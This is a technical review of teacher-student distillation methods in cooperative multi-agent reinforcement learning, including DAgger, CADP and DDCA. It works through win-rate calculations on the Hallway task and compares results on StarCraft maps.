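| 3s_vs_5z | 1.9% | 43.9% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 33.9% | 70.8% |
| Average | 47.8% | 68.9% |

QPLEX's average also rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, and DMIX's from 50.4% to 67.0%. These gains do not show that accumulated decomposition error was the cause, because a teacher that has access to the full state may simply learn a better policy. The teacher is also easier to copy on these maps, because a student can infer part of the full state from the time alone.

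With the normal sight range of 9, IGM-DA did not reliably improve performance, and it lowered performance on 3s_vs_5z. Hong and colleagues explain that agents can see most of what matters at this range, so there is little decomposition error to remove.

The "DA" stands for DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In behavioural cloning, the teacher plays and the students learn from its games, so a student that makes a mistake can end up in a situation the data doesn't cover. In DAgger, the students play, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation they reach. On MMM2, DAgger did far better than behavioural cloning.

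### Copying a fast teacher in Hallway

Sometimes no choice of training data can make copying work. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student trained with the usual cross-entropy loss ends up averaging the teacher's policy over everything the student cannot see:

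$$\pi_{student}(a\mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{teacher}(a\mid s)\ \big|\ h\big]$$

In one example, an agent faces four doors. The first opens with a fixed code that the agent can learn, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every episode. A teacher that knows the order always opens the door that gives 2. A student that copies the teacher without knowing the order picks among the three at random and receives −0.67 on average, although it could have received 1 by using the code.

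Hallway has the same problem. The following calculation, which comes from none of these papers, uses the original version with two corridors of four cells and makes these assumptions:

- Both agents start on random cells, and their moves never fail.
- The teacher sees both positions. It walks each agent to its last cell and sends both to the goal as soon as both are there.
- The students remember their whole local history and learn from unlimited examples of the teacher's play.
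- In each situation, a student takes the action the teacher took most often.

A student on its last cell knows its own starting cell and how long the game has lasted. The table gives the share of cases in which the teacher would go at each step, and the step at which the student arrives as a result.

| Starting cell | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Arrival if ties mean stay | Arrival if ties mean go |
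|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | – | – | 3/4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 | 4 | 4 |

For example, a student that starts on cell 3 reaches its last cell after two steps. Its partner is already waiting if it started on cell 1, 2 or 3, so the teacher goes in three cases out of four and the student learns to go. The teacher wins every game. If the students break ties by staying, they each arrive at step 4 three times out of four and at step 3 otherwise, so they win $9/16 + 1/16 = 62.5\%$ of games. If they break ties by going, they win 37.5%. Students that choose at random in proportion to the teacher's frequencies win only 33%.

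Further learning from rewards could correct the first team. An agent that starts on cell 3 would do better by waiting one more step, and once both agents do so, they follow the timetable. If the agents in the second team take turns switching to their best replies, they reach the convention with arrival steps 3, 3, 3 and 4, which neither agent can improve alone.

DAgger does not help here. If the labels come only from the students' own games, the students settle on the 62.5% convention when ties mean stay and on the 37.5% convention when ties mean go. IGM-DA also keeps training its teacher on the students' games, but it still computes its value targets as if the teacher will choose every later action. So with enough data, the teacher would learn the same fast policy no matter who played the games.

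Copying is even less effective when the corridors differ in length. With corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells, the same calculation gives a win rate of 8.3% if agents break ties by staying and 6.7% if they break them by going. The agent in the long corridor usually finds the others waiting and learns to go at once, while the others learn to wait for it until step 9 or 10.

Students could copy the teacher's values instead of its choices, as in *CTDS* (2022), where a student approximates the teacher's utilities. Suppose those utilities rate each action by the best outcome the team could still reach. Going early then looks bad when averaged over the partner's possible positions, because it may lose the game, while waiting lowers the value by only 1%. In the four-cell version, students would wait until step 4 and win every game. In the 2, 6, 10 version, they would win only 10% of games, because the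 agent in the longest corridor is sure that the others are ready before they can be sure that it is.

### Restricting the teacher

The imitation gap disappears if the teacher's choice depends only on what the student can see. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) imposes this condition on a single agent. It trains encoders to map the teacher's and student's observations of the same state to nearly the same vector, from which the teacher chooses its actions. It also stops the teacher's reward signal from changing the encoders, since that signal would push them to include facts the student cannot recover. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) takes a softer approach and lowers the teacher's reward when its actions differ from the student's.

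A strict version of this condition would be of little use in Hallway, because a teacher that chose each agent's moves from that agent's history alone would face the same learning problem on which QMIX fails. The teacher needs extra information to find the reward, but agents without that information must be able to reproduce its behaviour.

A team of students can fail to copy its teacher even when every agent sees everything. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes three agents that must name numbers adding up to 10. The teacher's agents choose in turn. The first picks 3 or 4 at random, the second picks 3, and the third picks whatever brings the total to 10. The students choose at the same time, so the first and third each pick 3 or 4 independently, and the team succeeds only half the time. A teacher that always chose 4, 3, 3 would be just as good and easy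 to copy.

The MAGPO method therefore keeps the teacher close to the students throughout training. When the ratio between the probabilities that teacher and student give to an action leaves an allowed range, MAGPO pulls the teacher back towards the students. The students learn from both the teacher and the reward. On a number-matching task with five agents, plain copying scored 20, the fully centralised method used as MAGPO's teacher scored 48, and MAGPO scored 158. A tight limit on the ratio helped on this task but slowed learning on a warehouse task where the behaviour was easy to copy. MAGPO uses policy gradients instead of factorisation. The proof that its students never get worse assumes that all agents see the full state, and does not rule out stopping at an inferior convention.

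### Withdrawing shared information gradually

Another approach trains one set of agents and gradually takes the shared information away. In CADP, introduced by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?*, each agent takes a weighted average of vectors computed from all the agents' current observations. Attention sets the weight $c_{ij}$ that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Late in training, a pruning loss pushes the weight on an agent's own vector, $c_{ii}$, towards 1. Once it gets there, the agent no longer needs its teammates' observations. (As printed, the loss is a divergence that would be infinite whenever an agent listened to anyone else, so the code presumably uses a finite variant such as $-\log c_{ii}$.)

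Zhou and colleagues usually began pruning about three quarters of the way through training on StarCraft. Before that, agents deprived of the shared information won almost nothing. Soon afterwards they did about as well as agents that still had it. All the teams in this table play without messages, and the figures are averages over five runs:

| Method | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
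| QMIX | 43% | 70% | 24% |
| IGM-DA students | 54% | 0% | 18% |
| CTDS students | 51% | 34% | 57% |
| CADP with QMIX | 68% | 84% | 93% |

Neither IGM-DA nor its teacher won any games on corridor, so poor copying does not explain IGM-DA's failure there. CADP also improved VDN, QPLEX and MAPPO on all three maps. It helped on two football tasks as well, where each agent already observes as much as the global state contains. Sharing added no new information in those tasks, so the gain must come from easier learning.

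CADP did not solve Hallway in Wojtala and colleagues' test with corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells. It won 12.4% of games, only slightly more than QMIX. However, the researchers had tuned the start of pruning on two SMACv2 maps, where the best setting was to prune from the first step. If they kept that setting for Hallway, pruning pushed CADP's agents to ignore their teammates from the start. The result is weak evidence of what the agents would learn if pruning started late.

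### DDCA: a teacher that expects its students to take over

Wojtala and colleagues' method, DDCA (decentralised distillation of centralised agents), trains teacher and students at the same time. The teacher, POTIE, adds a transformer (a network built from layers of attention) to QMIX's usual networks. The transformer takes the internal vectors $m_i$ of all the agents' recurrent networks and returns an adjustment $z_i$ for each agent. Each agent's utilities then depend on $m_i + z_i$, and QMIX's mixer combines them. The weights of the transformer's last layer start at zero, so the teacher begins as ordinary QMIX and gradually learns to use shared information.

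CADP shares only current observations, whereas POTIE shares summaries of whole histories. Wojtala and colleagues found that sharing histories improved performance. In Hallway, the teammates' current positions are enough for a teacher, so sharing histories probably matters more in StarCraft.

The students are separate recurrent networks without the transformer. If $a_i^*$ is the action with the highest teacher utility for agent $i$, the student's loss is

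$$L_i(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a_i^*\mid h_i)$$

This cross-entropy loss requires the student to reproduce only the teacher's preferred action, not all of its utilities. On its own, the loss would produce the averaging described above, so DDCA makes two corrections.

The first puts the students' behaviour into the replay buffer. At each training step, the whole team follows the teacher with probability $p_t$ and the students otherwise, apart from random exploration. The probability falls over time:

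$$p_t = \max\big(p_{min},\ e^{-t/c}\big)$$

For Hallway, the best schedule reduced the teacher's share of control to its minimum of 5% after 1.2 million of the 2 million steps. By this formula, the students' share reaches half after about 280,000 steps and averages about 79% over the whole of training. The teacher therefore learns what happens in the situations its students get into, and the students learn what the teacher would do in those situations.

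The second correction changes the teacher's value targets. A normal target assumes that the teacher will choose the next action. In DDCA, the teacher and the student each have a 0.5 probability of choosing it, sampled separately for each agent in the pseudocode. A plan that works only if the teacher stays in control therefore gets a lower value.

In the four-cell version, this can change the teacher's behaviour. Suppose the students already follow the timetable, A starts on cell 1 and B on cell 2. The teacher usually plans to move B left immediately and then send both agents to the goal, but the students would still wait on the next step. With a separate choice for each agent, there is a 25% chance that both go and win, a 50% chance that one goes alone and loses, and a 25% chance that both wait and face the same risk again. Assuming accurate values and a discount factor of 0.99, moving B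 at once is worth about 3.7 out of 10.

If the teacher instead keeps B on cell 2 for two steps, both agents are ready just as the students are due to go. Teacher and students then agree at every step, and the plan is worth 9.7. The teacher does better by delaying B, and a student can copy that delay. If one draw decided for the whole team, the agents would never split up in this way. Moving B at once would then be worth about 9.8, so the teacher would still do that.

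The teacher doesn't follow the timetable perfectly. If both agents start on their last cells, it still sends them to the goal at once, because the correction affects only later actions. A student that starts there sees this in one game out of four, so it still learns to wait. Students that already follow the timetable can therefore keep following it under training, but the calculation does not show that they will learn it in the first place.

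### Solving Hallway without messages

With corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells, Wojtala and colleagues report these win rates over five runs:

| Method | Messages during play | Games won | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | No | 9.7% | 4.6 |
| CADP | No | 12.4% | 9.0 |
| DDCA | No | 80.4% | 22.5 |
| POTIE, the teacher alone | Yes | 96.1% | 8.6 |

Thirteen other message-free algorithms had failed on this version, and Wojtala and colleagues know of no earlier method that solved Hallway without messages during play. Their text reports "almost 100%" for the best schedule, which is higher than the figure in the table, and 60% to 90% for others. The table averages the last five evaluations of each run, so the two figures may come from different schedules or different points in training.

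As in the two-agent version, agents without messages can win nearly every game only if they arrive at one fixed step from almost every start, so any run that won nearly every game must have learned something very close to the timetable. An 80% win rate is less informative, because it could be an average of good and bad runs or the result of a convention of meeting at step 8, which wins exactly 80% of games.

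The ablations support the explanation based on copyable behaviour. Wojtala and colleagues credit the two corrections with solving Hallway. They also measured how often the teacher and students chose the same action. DDCA raised this agreement the most, both for single agents and for the whole team. In another comparison, they trained the teacher first and then had the students copy it for 40% of the original training time. DDCA often outperformed this method on the hard tasks.

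The result depends on the settings but does not require one exact choice. Several less suitable schedules solved the task in three of five runs, and a schedule that repeatedly lowered $p_t$ linearly from 1 to 0 also worked well. Hallway was solvable when the teacher supplied the next action for the value targets at least 20% of the time, and 50% worked best. A slightly larger transformer could make the teacher worse. DDCA therefore received more tuning on Hallway than the methods it beat.

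### StarCraft results

DDCA's advantage was less consistent on StarCraft. The paper shortened the time limits on the original maps to make them harder. The table includes the two hardest of these maps and one from SMACv2:

| Map | QMIX | CADP | DDCA | POTIE, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56.2% | 79.0% | 90.5% | 85.6% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 18.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 84.8% |
| zerg_10_vs_11 | 24.5% | 14.9% | 27.9% | 34.8% |

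On 6h_vs_8z, DDCA's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 32.4 percentage points) that its lead over CADP is weak evidence that it performs better. Plain copying did better than DDCA with both corrections there, and Wojtala and colleagues suggest that the change to the value targets hindered learning. On zerg_10_vs_11, DDCA beat QMIX by less than the standard deviation of either method, and the replay correction did not help.

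The students' remaining deficit on these two maps could come from imperfect copying or from information they cannot obtain without messages, and the win rates alone are not enough to tell which.

On simpler maps, copying the teacher with a plain cross-entropy loss was usually enough to match its performance. Copying all the teacher's utilities with a squared-error loss, as in CTDS, did clearly worse in Wojtala and colleagues' tests. On zerg_10_vs_11, a million training steps took 12.9 hours for POTIE alone, compared with 6.5 hours for QMIX. The students don't use the transformer when they play, so it adds no computation then.
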